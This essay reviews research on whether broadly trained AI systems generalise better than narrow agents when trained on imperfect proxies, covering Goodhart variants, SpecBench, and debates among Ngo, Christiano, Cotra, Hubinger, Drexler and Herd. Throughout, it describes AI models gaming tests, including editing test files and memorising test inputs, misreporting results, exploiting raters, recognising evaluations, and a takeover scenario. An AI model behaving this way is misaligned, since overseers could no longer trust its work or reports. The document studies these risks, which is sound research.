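# Do broadly trained AI systems generalise better than narrow-objective agents when the training signal is an imperfect proxy?

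## What is being compared, and what Goodhart's law says about it

Engineers train most AI systems by scoring what the system does and adjusting it to raise the score. The score is seldom what they care about. A company that wants working software may score a coding system by whether automated tests pass, and a company that wants a helpful assistant may score its replies by people's ratings. These tests and ratings are *proxies*, measurable signals that stand in for the *true objective*, which is what the designers want the system to achieve but usually cannot measure directly. Under enough pressure to raise the score, a system can learn to raise it in ways that don't advance the true objective, or that harm it.

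The obvious remedy for an imperfect proxy is a better one. Another is to keep the proxy and train the system more broadly. A *narrow-objective agent* learns one task or one score, with little other training, such as a program that learns a single video game from its points total. A *broadly trained system*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns across many tasks, roles and situations. The hope is that broad training leaves a system with something closer to what its designers meant, since a trick that raises the score in one situation may fail in most others. This is hard to test, partly because people use "broad" and "generalises better" to mean different things.

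### How a proxy enters training

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts in an environment (a game, a code repository, a conversation), receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designers choose the rule that computes the reward, and whatever the rule leaves out has no direct influence on what the system learns.

*Pretraining* comes earlier and involves no reward of this kind. A language model learns to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. This gives it wide knowledge without specialising it for any particular job. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of that model on smaller and more selected material, for example by imitating sample answers or through reinforcement learning.

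A *reward model* is a separate network that predicts the judgement a person or another AI system would give. Training uses this prediction as the reward. Engineers usually use a reward model to reduce costs. The post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes a case in which a perfect reward signal exists but is too expensive to use directly, so engineers train a substitute. The substitute gives wrong answers on some inputs that differ from its training data.

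*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, joins these pieces. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and the language model then trains against that score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

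Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The other term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has drifted from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this round of training. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. A low $\beta$ lets the model drift further to reach a high score, so $\beta$ is one of the settings that control *Goodhart pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a system to score well on a proxy.

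For mathematics and programming, engineers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same reward as sound reasoning, so such checks may be easier to game than people tend to assume.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

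The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Neither this nor the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", explains why this happens.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its model, a regulator cannot act on the goal $G$, so they allow only states of the world in which the metric $M$ reaches a threshold $c$. A higher $c$ means stronger selection.

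*Regressional* Goodhart requires only that the metric be noisy. Let $M = G + \text{noise}$. A state with a very high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it probably has lucky noise as well. If goal and noise both follow bell curves of the same width around zero, a state that scores 4 has an average true value of 2. In this model, harder selection still finds better states, but they are less good than their scores. For example, if we draw a hundred answers from a language model and keep the one that a noisy rater scores highest, part of its winning margin will be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric escapes this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that it nevertheless seems the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because a designer who knows the size of the noise can discount the score correctly, but the discount does not supply the information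 that the metric lacked.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves outside the observed range in which the metric tracked the goal. The learned relationship may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve. Or the world may behave differently past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they were designed for. In AI, a reward model that learned from ordinary answers can give high scores to bizarre ones, and training will then produce more of them. More optimisation pressure can then make the true outcome worse. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change in behaviour is sharp, which makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional error.

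*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a metric and a goal were correlated before anyone intervened, but changing the metric does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the standard AI example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. A language model trained against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

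*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent, with its own goals, that acts on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI example is a coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out this variant because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026, experimenters were building environments to study this behaviour. *Countdown-Code*, for example, gives models write access to both the solution file and the test file.

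It is arguable whether a model that edits its tests counts as an adversary. *Countdown-Code* attributes the behaviour to the incentives and a badly specified proxy, without assuming intent to deceive. On that reading, the behaviour is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal failure in which someone sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

How much broad training can help depends on which of the four mechanisms is involved. Training a system on more kinds of task does not remove noise from the ratings. Extremal failure depends on the range of data used to train the reward model, and broader training of the system it scores does not widen that range. Comparisons that include short good answers and long bad ones would weaken the link between length and score. For test editing, broad training could plausibly give a system firmer habits of honest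 work or make it better at finding the test file, and Goodhart's law does not predict which.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in ways that fail the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the term its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, and hackable otherwise.

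Take a coding agent whose score is the share of tests its program passes. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a preprint from the company Weco AI, built 30 programming tasks around this situation, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time; for a database, they check selecting, joining and grouping separately. The hidden tests combine those features, as the specification says real users will. The measure of reward hacking is

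$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. The agents revise their code against the visible tests over many steps, so the Goodhart pressure here comes from repeated revision and selection while the agent works, with no further training involved. Nearly all of them came close to full marks on the visible tests. On the hidden tests they did worse, and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. The visible tests reward such a table as highly as a real compiler, which is what it means for the reward to be wrong.

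$\Delta$ measures how far the proxy overstates the true result, but it does not show whether the agent cheated. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming, because a program that truly met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails to make its parts work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

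Now suppose the coding agent's reward is repaired, so that every training task comes with tests so thorough that only correct programs pass. Two rules still earn the same reward in training: "write the program the user asked for" and "do whatever makes the tests pass". After release, a user hands over a project in which one test contains a mistake. An agent that learned the first rule would report the mistake, while an agent that learned the second would add a special case to satisfy the faulty test, perhaps very skilfully. The second agent's behaviour is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

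The word "competently" excludes failures of capability, such as an agent writing gibberish in an unfamiliar programming language. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, and that its behaviour fit some other goal. One of the paper's examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, asking the user for each value before it answers. Gopher then handled expressions with one unknown and with three. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

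*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* also describes a real coding experiment in which correct training examples led to worse behaviour. The experimenters collected answers from a model under a prompt that encouraged gaming the tests, discarded every answer that did so, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 146 honest answers without the encouraging prompt. GPT-4o then gamed tests more often. The likely cause is the written reasoning that came with the answers. Half of it mentioned a test case, and 32% of it stated an intention to pass the tests. Training seems to have reinforced this focus on the tests along with the honest answers.

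The experiment fits the usual definition of goal misgeneralisation imperfectly, because it used imitation instead of a reward and the extra gaming appeared on the same kind of task as in training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed tests often, did so less after the same training. Still, the experiment is good evidence that correct labels do not fully determine what a model learns from them.

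Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, but merging the two hides a difference that affects whether broader training helps. If an agent hacks the reward by passing weak visible tests with a lookup table, a thousand more projects with equally weak tests will reward lookup tables just as much. In goal misgeneralisation, the tests are right but the agent has learned the wrong rule, and a modest number of projects in which the rival rules earn different rewards may correct it.

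### What "broad" can mean

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to building capable systems, which mark the ends of a spectrum. In the *task-based approach*, designers optimise a system for each task. In the *generalisation-based approach*, they aim for a system that can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training. The language model GPT-3 was an early example of the second approach, and human beings are the best example. Ngo expected the generalisation-based approach to matter most for tasks where data is scarce, such as running a company, which nobody can practise a million times.

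Two years later, in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described to the host, Daniel Filan, three ways of thinking about generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. He argued that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised heuristics, but that each of these abilities requires something that "isn't just memorized".

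Ngo's distinction concerns where a system's abilities come from, not which goals they will serve. It only partly matches the distinction between narrow and broad systems. A system trained separately on a thousand tasks is both task-based and broad. A current coding agent mixes the two approaches, with general pretraining followed by heavy optimisation on one kind of task. Interpreting the evidence therefore requires knowing exactly what an experimenter made broader, and there are three main possibilities.

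*Breadth of situations* is the range of environments, prompts and roles used in training. For example, a coding agent's training can expand from one programming language to twenty while the agent is still rewarded for passing the tests. The number of situations matters less than whether they distinguish the intended goal from other goals the agent could learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed" after its agents learned the wrong goal in the game CoinRun despite training on endlessly varied levels.

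*Breadth of what is rewarded* is the range of things that training scores. For the coding agent, these might include passing tests, writing readable code, reporting honestly what it did and staying within its permissions. If one reward model grades a thousand tasks by the same standard, training covers many situations but rewards only one thing, and a blind spot in the reward model recurs in all of them.

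*Breadth of pretraining* is the range of text a model learns from before it is trained with rewards. A coding agent built on a language model starts with some notion of what cheating on a test is and why people object to it, but it also knows a lot about how to cheat. A game-playing agent trained from random weights starts with none of this knowledge.

A chatbot is broader than a game-playing agent in all three ways, and also larger, so comparing the two cannot show which kind of breadth made a difference. A more informative experiment changes one kind of breadth, holds the others fixed, and ideally compares the result with a *compute-matched baseline*, a model that used the same amount of computation without the added breadth.

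### What "generalises better" can mean

"Generalise better" can refer to at least four outcomes. The first is *skill in new situations*, such as the coding agent working in a language it never trained on. The second is *a smaller gap between proxy and true objective*, such as a lower $\Delta$. The third is *keeping the intended goal under change*, which one can observe only where the intended goal and its rivals require different actions, as with the faulty test. The fourth is *no spread of bad behaviour*, meaning that a fault learned in one area stays there. The opposite of this fourth outcome is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

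An invented example shows how these can differ. Two coding agents are rewarded for the share of tests they pass. The narrow one has trained only on small programs in one language, while the broad one has trained on large projects in twenty. Both now receive a project in a language neither has trained on.

| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow agent | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
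| Broad agent | 98% | 60% | 38 points |

The broad agent is far more skilful, and its program does about twice as much of what the user wanted, but its gap is nineteen times as large. If it produced that gap partly by finding the test files, as it had learned to do in twenty other languages, and writing special cases for them, then it competently pursued the wrong goal in a setting where the narrow agent could hardly pursue any goal. If it has also started to tell users that untested features work, the fault has spread from code to conversation, where the narrow agent does nothing. A user who checks the finished software would still choose the broad agent, but someone who sees only the report on the visible tests is safer with the narrow one, because its failure is obvious.

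Empirical evidence on whether skill narrows or widens the gap is mixed. In *SpecBench*, models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. Every model did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones also passed more of the hidden tests. This is a correlation across commercial and open models that differ in every kind of breadth at once. Since $\Delta$ also counts honest failures, greater skill would shrink it even if the inclination to cheat stayed constant. The gap also depends heavily on the task, with the largest being 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. Giving the agents more steps to revise their work did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often grew worse.

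*Countdown-Code* found that models that could solve the mathematical problems by legitimate reasoning stopped doing so and instead used exploits that took less effort and earned high reward.

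## The arguments for and against broad training

Researchers argued about whether broad training protects against a bad proxy years before they had systems to test it on. They disagree about which rule a system will learn when several would earn the same reward in training, and about whether adding more tasks changes which one it learns.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a future in which AI gradually steers society towards whatever is easy to measure. Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, reasoned roughly as follows:

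1. People can use trial and error to find a system that achieves a goal only if they can measure whether it does.
2. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it will speed up the pursuit of measurable goals more than the pursuit of other goals.
3. Measurable goals differ from what people want. Reported crime differs from crime, and reported life satisfaction differs from a good life.
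4. As AI systems make more of society's decisions, society will therefore get more of what it measures, at the expense of what it wants.

In the comments, Christiano said he did not expect crude failures. Developers could train a system to produce results that people find acceptable when they watch them on video, and such a system would probably avoid killing anyone. He worried that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong in ways too complicated for the viewers to grasp. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the system might tamper with the cameras, a failure Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could notice and penalise, so he expected tampering to happen late. Shulman also doubted that the slow drift could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to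 build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, and people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose control altogether.

Christiano's argument doesn't require the systems to be narrow, but some readers took it that way. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarised it as a claim about increasingly powerful "special-purpose AI". Ngo read it similarly in 2021, and his objection is one of the clearest early arguments for generality. He thought that gaming a measure on a large scale, against people who fight back, required reasoning about as general as a human's, which a system trained on one metric would lack. To hide its failures, for example, a police AI would have to suppress surveys and overcome the objections of its own department. A general system could do this, but it would also be easier to train towards vague goals, just as people can learn a new job from a few examples and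 loose instructions. So the systems most able to do serious harm by gaming a metric would also have the least need to be trained on one.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. He was also agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measures used in training or unrelated goals that arose along the way, since he expected both to end badly. Ngo later noted on his post that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that part of his reply. The exchange then turned to what goals a system learns from many tasks that people score imperfectly, a question more useful for comparing broad and narrow training.

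### Following instructions or earning high ratings

Ngo argued for breadth because a narrow goal gives a system little guidance on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a system learns to reduce reported crime over ten minutes, and then over a hundred. Doing so over a year is a completely different activity, and the short tasks don't show what the goal means over that period. Ngo therefore doubted that such a goal would carry over. "Follow instructions" has an advantage because every task provides another example of it. He expected simulated tasks and language pretraining together to supply enough examples to specify the concept. His argument relies on breadth in both situations and pretraining.

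Christiano pointed out that the same tasks provide just as many examples of "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" as of "follow instructions". Both rules apply to any task, and neither has been tested on a task that lasts a year. Training also favours the ratings rule wherever the two conflict. Suppose a person rates a system's work on 1,000 tasks and misjudges ten of them, preferring a polished wrong answer to a plain right one. A system that follows instructions loses reward on those ten, and a system that seeks high ratings doesn't. With 100,000 tasks and the same rater, there are about 1,000 such cases, all of which favour the system that seeks high ratings.

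The example shows that the effect of broad training depends on the kind of error in the reward. A *task-specific error* occurs in one task or environment but not in others, such as a faulty test in a single software project. Adding projects makes a habit of exploiting that test less useful, since it isn't rewarded elsewhere. A *shared error* occurs in every task, such as when the same grader scores them all and always misses the same kind of mistake. Adding tasks then gives the system more practice at exploiting the error. Ngo's argument is convincing for task-specific errors, but Christiano's objection concerns shared ones.

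Ngo had two replies. The first was that a motive to do what people ask could form before a motive to impress them becomes useful. A system in training sees its instructions and acts on them, but it need not see its reward, and early on it may have no concept of reward and little ability to fool anyone. He conceded that fooling people earns more reward when the two motives conflict, and called his intuitions on the matter "very fuzzy". Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks of the labelling process. Later developments weaken Ngo's reply further, because a language model trained on the modern internet has seen descriptions of reward models and human raters before it receives its first reward, so it does not have to discover the concept later.

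His other reply was that the feedback used to train a system must be cheap, because training needs so much of it, but the evidence people use to decide whether to deploy a system or later withdraw it can be far more expensive. Another commenter suggested 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the behaviour of the most powerful systems. A system that had learned to game the cheap feedback would not have been trained on the more expensive evidence, which could therefore reveal this.

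Christiano expected the difference to be smaller. He argued that developers will adjust their training methods until their systems also do well on the measurements that are harder to collect, and he thought it realistic to gather 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. If training already works on tasks lasting from a second to a month, a range of about six orders of magnitude, then two years is only about one order further. More fundamentally, he thought the two kinds of measurement differ only in degree, whereas what people really want is something else that nobody can define cleanly. Ngo replied that year-long trial and error is too slow to shape a system much, and that people improve things mainly through deliberate design and quick experiments.

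By the end, Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to the argument than he had been at first. He now found it more plausible that a system would learn to seek ratings, because many kinds of training could teach it to, which was also why he had thought it would learn to follow instructions. He had no strong opinion on how likely this was. He also complained that the argument depended on which generalisation is "natural", an idea that nobody had examined properly. Christiano agreed that this was critical, and said that his story was probably unrealistic in many of its details.

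Christiano also gave rough probabilities. He often argued against pessimists that people who really tried would have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting some version of the generalisation they intended, and he would argue against optimists that the chance was at most 50% or 75%. His main reference point was breeding animals for friendliness, which he considered plausible but challenging. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each system stays helpful long enough to help train a slightly more capable one. These figures are guesses, but they are much more optimistic than the view that broad training fails by default, which people sometimes attribute to him.

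If shared error is the problem, one natural remedy is to broaden what training rewards by using graders that make different mistakes. For example, a program can check whether code passes its tests, while an AI judge reads the code and the accompanying report. This should remove some faults, because a crude trick that satisfies the program may look absurd to the judge, and a persuasive report cannot make failing code pass. But if the program grades some tasks and the judge grades others, a model may learn to recognise which grader it faces and exploit that one. If both grade every task, fewer faults should survive, but people will find them harder to catch because they pass the tests and also look reasonable to a reader.

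### Capable models and the training game

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, developed the worry about ratings into an argument about exactly the kind of broad training that AI companies might use. She called the method *human feedback on diverse tasks*. Developers train one powerful network to master many challenging tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing and game play, and use people's judgements as a large part of the reward. In outline, she argued:

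1. Hard and varied tasks teach a model a great deal about the world, including how people think and how its own training works.
2. Human raters make predictable mistakes. They may, for instance, prefer a reassuring report to an accurate one.
3. A model that understands its raters can earn more reward by exploiting those mistakes than by always being honest. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever earns the most reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".
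4. Once copies of such a model do most scientific research, faster than people can follow, the model could get more of what it wants by taking control than by continuing to obey.

Cotra's conclusion depends on the assumptions that the company is racing its competitors, that the method scales to very capable systems, and that safety work mostly consists of correcting behaviour that looks bad to the people who check it. Better feedback would reduce the rewards for dishonesty, but she did not expect ordinary improvements to remove them.

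The harm from breadth comes in at the first premise. A narrow agent can find a flaw in its score by chance and repeat whatever worked, whereas a broadly trained model can understand why the flaw exists and look for similar ones elsewhere. On this argument, the general understanding that Ngo hoped would help a model follow vague instructions also helps it understand its graders.

The weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth. Training selects behaviour, and a model can exploit its raters without having reward, or anything else, as a long-term aim. It might acquire many local habits, such as flattering users in conversation and hiding failed tests in code. These would be reward hacking, but they would give the model no reason to seize power. Cotra considered the possibility that a model might not care about reward itself, and answered that a model with some other ambition would also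 have reason to behave well in training and take control later. This is right if the model has such an ambition, but the first three premises do not establish that it will.

### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives one reason to expect ambitions of this kind. A training process searches for a system that scores well. It may find a set of fixed reactions, or it may find a *learned optimiser*, which itself searches for the actions that best serve some internal objective. A chess program that looks ahead is an optimiser in this sense, though its programmers wrote the search by hand. A learned optimiser's internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

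Their claim about breadth is that varied tasks make learned optimisers more likely. Suppose training has a total budget of $P$ units of optimisation to spend on $N$ situations, and each situation needs its own distinct behaviour. Training can spend the budget on fixed reactions, in which case each situation gets a share. Or it can spend part of the budget, $f(x)$, on finding a system that does $x$ units of optimisation for itself in whatever situation it meets. The average amount of optimisation per situation is then

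$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The resources used to build the search, $f(x)$, are spread over all $N$ situations, whereas each situation gets the full benefit, $x$. Suppose, for illustration, that $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. For a narrow system with one situation, the best choice is $x = 0.5$, which raises the total only from 10,000 to 10,000.25. For a broad system with 100 situations, the best choice is $x = 50$, which raises the average from 100 to 125.

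Much of this argument depends on the assumption that every situation needs a distinct behaviour. Real tasks overlap, and a system can handle many of them with shared knowledge rather than search. The model also gives no reason to think that the internal objective will be wrong. Training on varied situations should make a wrong objective less likely, provided that in some of them it would lead to different behaviour from the intended one. Broad training therefore makes a system more likely to have an objective of its own, but also provides more opportunities to correct that objective. The argument does not show which effect is larger. Since 2019, language models that reason at length before answering have made it more plausible that broadly trained systems search for solutions, but it remains unclear what stable objective, if any, the search serves.

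### Narrow services

Avoiding general training is one response to the risk that it produces a system with objectives of its own. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made that case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people want advanced AI to provide a large set of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical diagnosis. Each is a bounded task that a system can perform with limited information, time and resources. Developing new services is also a bounded task. He concluded that society could have AI for nearly everything without building an agent that pursues broad goals over long periods.

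Drexler's case for narrow systems does not depend on their generalising better than broad ones. A translation service that has learned to exploit its quality score will produce bad translations, perhaps worse than a general system's. But its only task is translation and it has no access to anything else, so its failures stay small. Separate services may also fail in different ways, whereas one general system behind all of them would repeat the same mistake in every service.

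Ngo and Christiano's exchange about Facebook's newsfeed is a good test of this reassurance. Ngo described the newsfeed as a non-agent that weakly steers the future towards political polarisation. Christiano thought it steered the world about as much as a toaster steers it towards more toast. Improving a toaster doesn't make it better at filling the world with toast, and he saw no reason why improving the newsfeed would make it better at polarising people. He was more concerned about automated testing that selects for long-term effects on users, because scaling it up would steer the future towards whatever the selection favoured. The harm from a narrow system therefore depends on what its one metric measures and over what period.

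Some narrow tasks are dangerous in themselves. Ngo, who was otherwise sceptical of risks from narrow AI, singled out manipulation. Many people can give detailed feedback on it, persuading one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough that old data stays useful. A narrow system could become very good at such a task without knowing much else. But a narrow system trained on a flawed proxy can still be worth having. Ngo observed that search engines have greatly improved people's access to information even though companies optimise them mainly for measurable results.

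Drexler's proposal also has a practical difficulty, because companies have found that starting from a general model is often the cheapest way to get a good narrow service. A coding agent or medical assistant built this way has a narrow job, but that does not remove what the model learned in broad pretraining. Its safety would have to come from limits on what it can access and do.

### Whether alignment travels as far as skill

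These disagreements stem from a more general one about whether a system's skills carry over to new environments better than the goals it learned in training. If they do, broad training could lead to goal misgeneralisation in more and more settings.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the best-known statement of this view in 2022. One argument for it is that almost any training improves skill, even when the designers have made a mistake. Suppose that engineers mean to train a model on weather records but accidentally load Spanish Wikipedia. The model won't learn much about weather, but it will learn Spanish and a lot of facts. A mistake in the data meant to teach honesty has no similar benefit, because the model learns something other than honesty. Adding tasks therefore improves a model's skill fairly reliably, but improves its alignment only where the designers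 have got the reward right.

Another argument is that a capable model can correct false beliefs after training but may not correct flawed values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems about logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If it uses that rule to design a bridge, its calculations won't agree, and a capable model will trace the fault and correct it. A model that learned from flawed ratings to be kind and also to make people depend on it may notice this about itself, but no calculation fails as a result. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. Similarly, people try to calm down when their adrenaline rises during an exam, because adrenaline, though a product of evolution, gets in the way of what they want. They don't try to correct their evolved desire for sex, even when contraception means it no longer leads to children.

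A model could in principle want to have the values its trainers intended, and would then treat its own flaws as errors to fix. Pessimists accept this but argue that trainers must first instil that wish cleanly enough to outweigh the model's other motives. This resembles Christiano's hope for a series of short steps, and it makes the wish to accept correction a better target for early training than a complete set of values.

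Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, holds that alignment probably generalises further than capability, mainly because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Very few of the people who can tell that a famine is bad could prevent one. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns them while learning about the world, before anyone trains it with rewards. Such a model should be able to judge a new situation at least as soon as it can act effectively there. His argument relies on the breadth of pretraining, and the pessimists' examples of faulty rewards have little bearing on that.

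Much of this dispute arises because the two sides use "alignment" to mean different things. Millidge has a strong case that broad models will know what people value. Soares and those who agree with him are talking about which values a model acts on, and a model that knows human values well can use that knowledge to predict what a rater wants to hear. Pretraining text also contains plenty of human vice, so if training selects among characters a model has already learned, as one theory holds, it could select a bad one. Millidge's argument does establish that the intended goal is available for a broadly pretrained model to learn.

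### Broadening alignment training itself

Most of the arguments so far concern variety in a system's ordinary work. Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in a lab that modelled brain function with neural networks, has proposed broadening the training that teaches good conduct. Current systems learn to behave well mainly as chatbots and as agents with limited powers. Herd thinks it unwise to hope that this good behaviour will generalise on its own to a decision about whether to escape human control.

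He first argues that situations don't divide simply into those that resemble the training data and those that don't. His example is a network that learns to recognise forks from examples with three and five tines. A fork with four tines falls between the training examples. A fork with six is unfamiliar only in its number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several ways. All three are *out-of-distribution*, which means they differ from the training data in some way that matters, but the network is much more likely to fail on the last.

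Herd would broaden alignment training in two ways. One is to include more types of decision, such as whether to evade human control, what to do if given the chance to run the world, and how to think about one's own goals. The other is to present each type in many contexts, varying the details, length and room for reasoning. For the second, he draws on a 2016 experiment in which engineers trained a drone's controller entirely in simulation. Varying the simulated lighting, wall textures and furniture greatly improved its flying in real buildings. The added examples could be a small share of all training, so they might add little to its cost.

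He does not claim this would solve the problem, and he describes how it could backfire. Suppose developers train a model to seek power ruthlessly, then add a final round of training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant. If the model reasons well, it might later notice the conflict and decide it had been mistaken about its goals. The extra training on questions about goals would then have given the developers false confidence.

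Readers raised several objections:

- One said that, as they understood it, Anthropic had already tried this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the result was a model more likely to recognise when it was being tested. Herd accepted that the attempt had "pretty much backfired". He suspected that the examples had been too few and too alike, so that the model learned to classify them as tests, and thought that more varied contexts might help, though he wasn't sure how much.
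- Another asked why anyone would train on generated examples of good decisions instead of using the process that generated them. If that process is good, it could make the decisions directly, and if it is sloppy, the training is worth little. Herd answered that training is more efficient than running the process every time, and that a capable model might find it easier to ignore a written instruction than a trained disposition.
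- A third objection was that nobody knows what the relevant dimensions are. It is easy to count the tines on a fork. The space of possible texts has thousands of dimensions with no obvious meaning, and covering even slightly more of it might take many times more data.

Herd largely conceded the last point. A model may represent honesty in general, but it may also represent being honest only when someone could detect a lie, and training could strengthen either. Replying to this objection led him to doubt complicated alignment targets and to favour training for something simple, such as following instructions. This brings the discussion back to Ngo's proposal and the difficulty Christiano found in it.

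### What an experiment could check

Christiano observed that people could not tell the good generalisation from the bad ones, because all of them would look good for a long time. An experimenter can tell them apart by planting a known flaw in the reward and measuring the true objective separately. The experimenter could train one group of models on ten kinds of task and another on a thousand, using the same total computation. If each task has its own flaw, Ngo and Christiano should both expect the broader group to show the smaller gap between proxy and true objective. If all the tasks share one flaw, Christiano's argument implies that the broader group will exploit it at least as much, and will keep exploiting it on new tasks. Ngo's argument about the order of learning implies much less exploitation if models become able to use the flaw only late in training, and the experimenter can vary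 that timing directly.

If Cotra is right, a model will exploit its graders more when it knows how they work. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical models different amounts of information about the grader. The exploitation should also extend to situations where the model has never been rewarded for it, and increase when the model has reason to think that nobody will check. If models have only learned local habits, exploitation should stay close to the tasks that rewarded it. If Hubinger and his co-authors are right, networks trained on more varied tasks will contain more internal search. This is harder to test from behaviour, since a large collection of fixed reactions can look like search, so researchers would have to look inside the networks.

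Drexler's argument implies that a narrow system will do less damage outside its task than a broad system with the same gap, but it implies no advantage in the size of the gap. A fair comparison would therefore give both systems the same access, then restrict each in turn, to see whether the protection comes from narrow training or just from limited permissions.

To test the dispute between Soares and Millidge, an experimenter could contaminate a small part of the reward, test models on tasks progressively further from training, and record both their skill and how often they still pursue the intended goal. Soares's view predicts that models will stop pursuing that goal while they are still highly skilled. On Millidge's view, the goal should last at least as long as the skill, and broader pretraining should help preserve it even among equally skilled models.

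Herd proposes leaving an entire type of decision out of training, such as whether to accept being shut down, and then testing it in settings that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. He would expect models trained on other decisions in many contexts to do better on this test than models trained on those decisions in only a few contexts. His critics would expect most of the improvement to disappear when models cannot tell they are being tested.

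## What mathematical results show and what they assume

Ngo and Christiano could not settle by argument which goals broad training produces. Other researchers have proved theorems about simpler questions, such as when a higher score can come with a worse result and whether stopping early prevents this. None of the theorems below compares a broadly trained system with a narrow one, so we can only infer something about breadth from their assumptions.

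### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy can be unhackable, so that raising it never lowers the true return. In their setting, an environment has a finite number of states, and a system follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward depends only on the state and the action. Let $\eta(s,a)$ be the average number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less. The expected return is then

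$$J = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta(s,a).$$

If every policy is possible, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. The proof depends on the return $J$ being a weighted sum of visit counts. Two rewards that rank policies differently correspond to different directions in the space of visit counts, and some small step in that space raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Such a step exists within the set of all policies and also within the set of policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, so the result still holds if we consider only well-trained systems.

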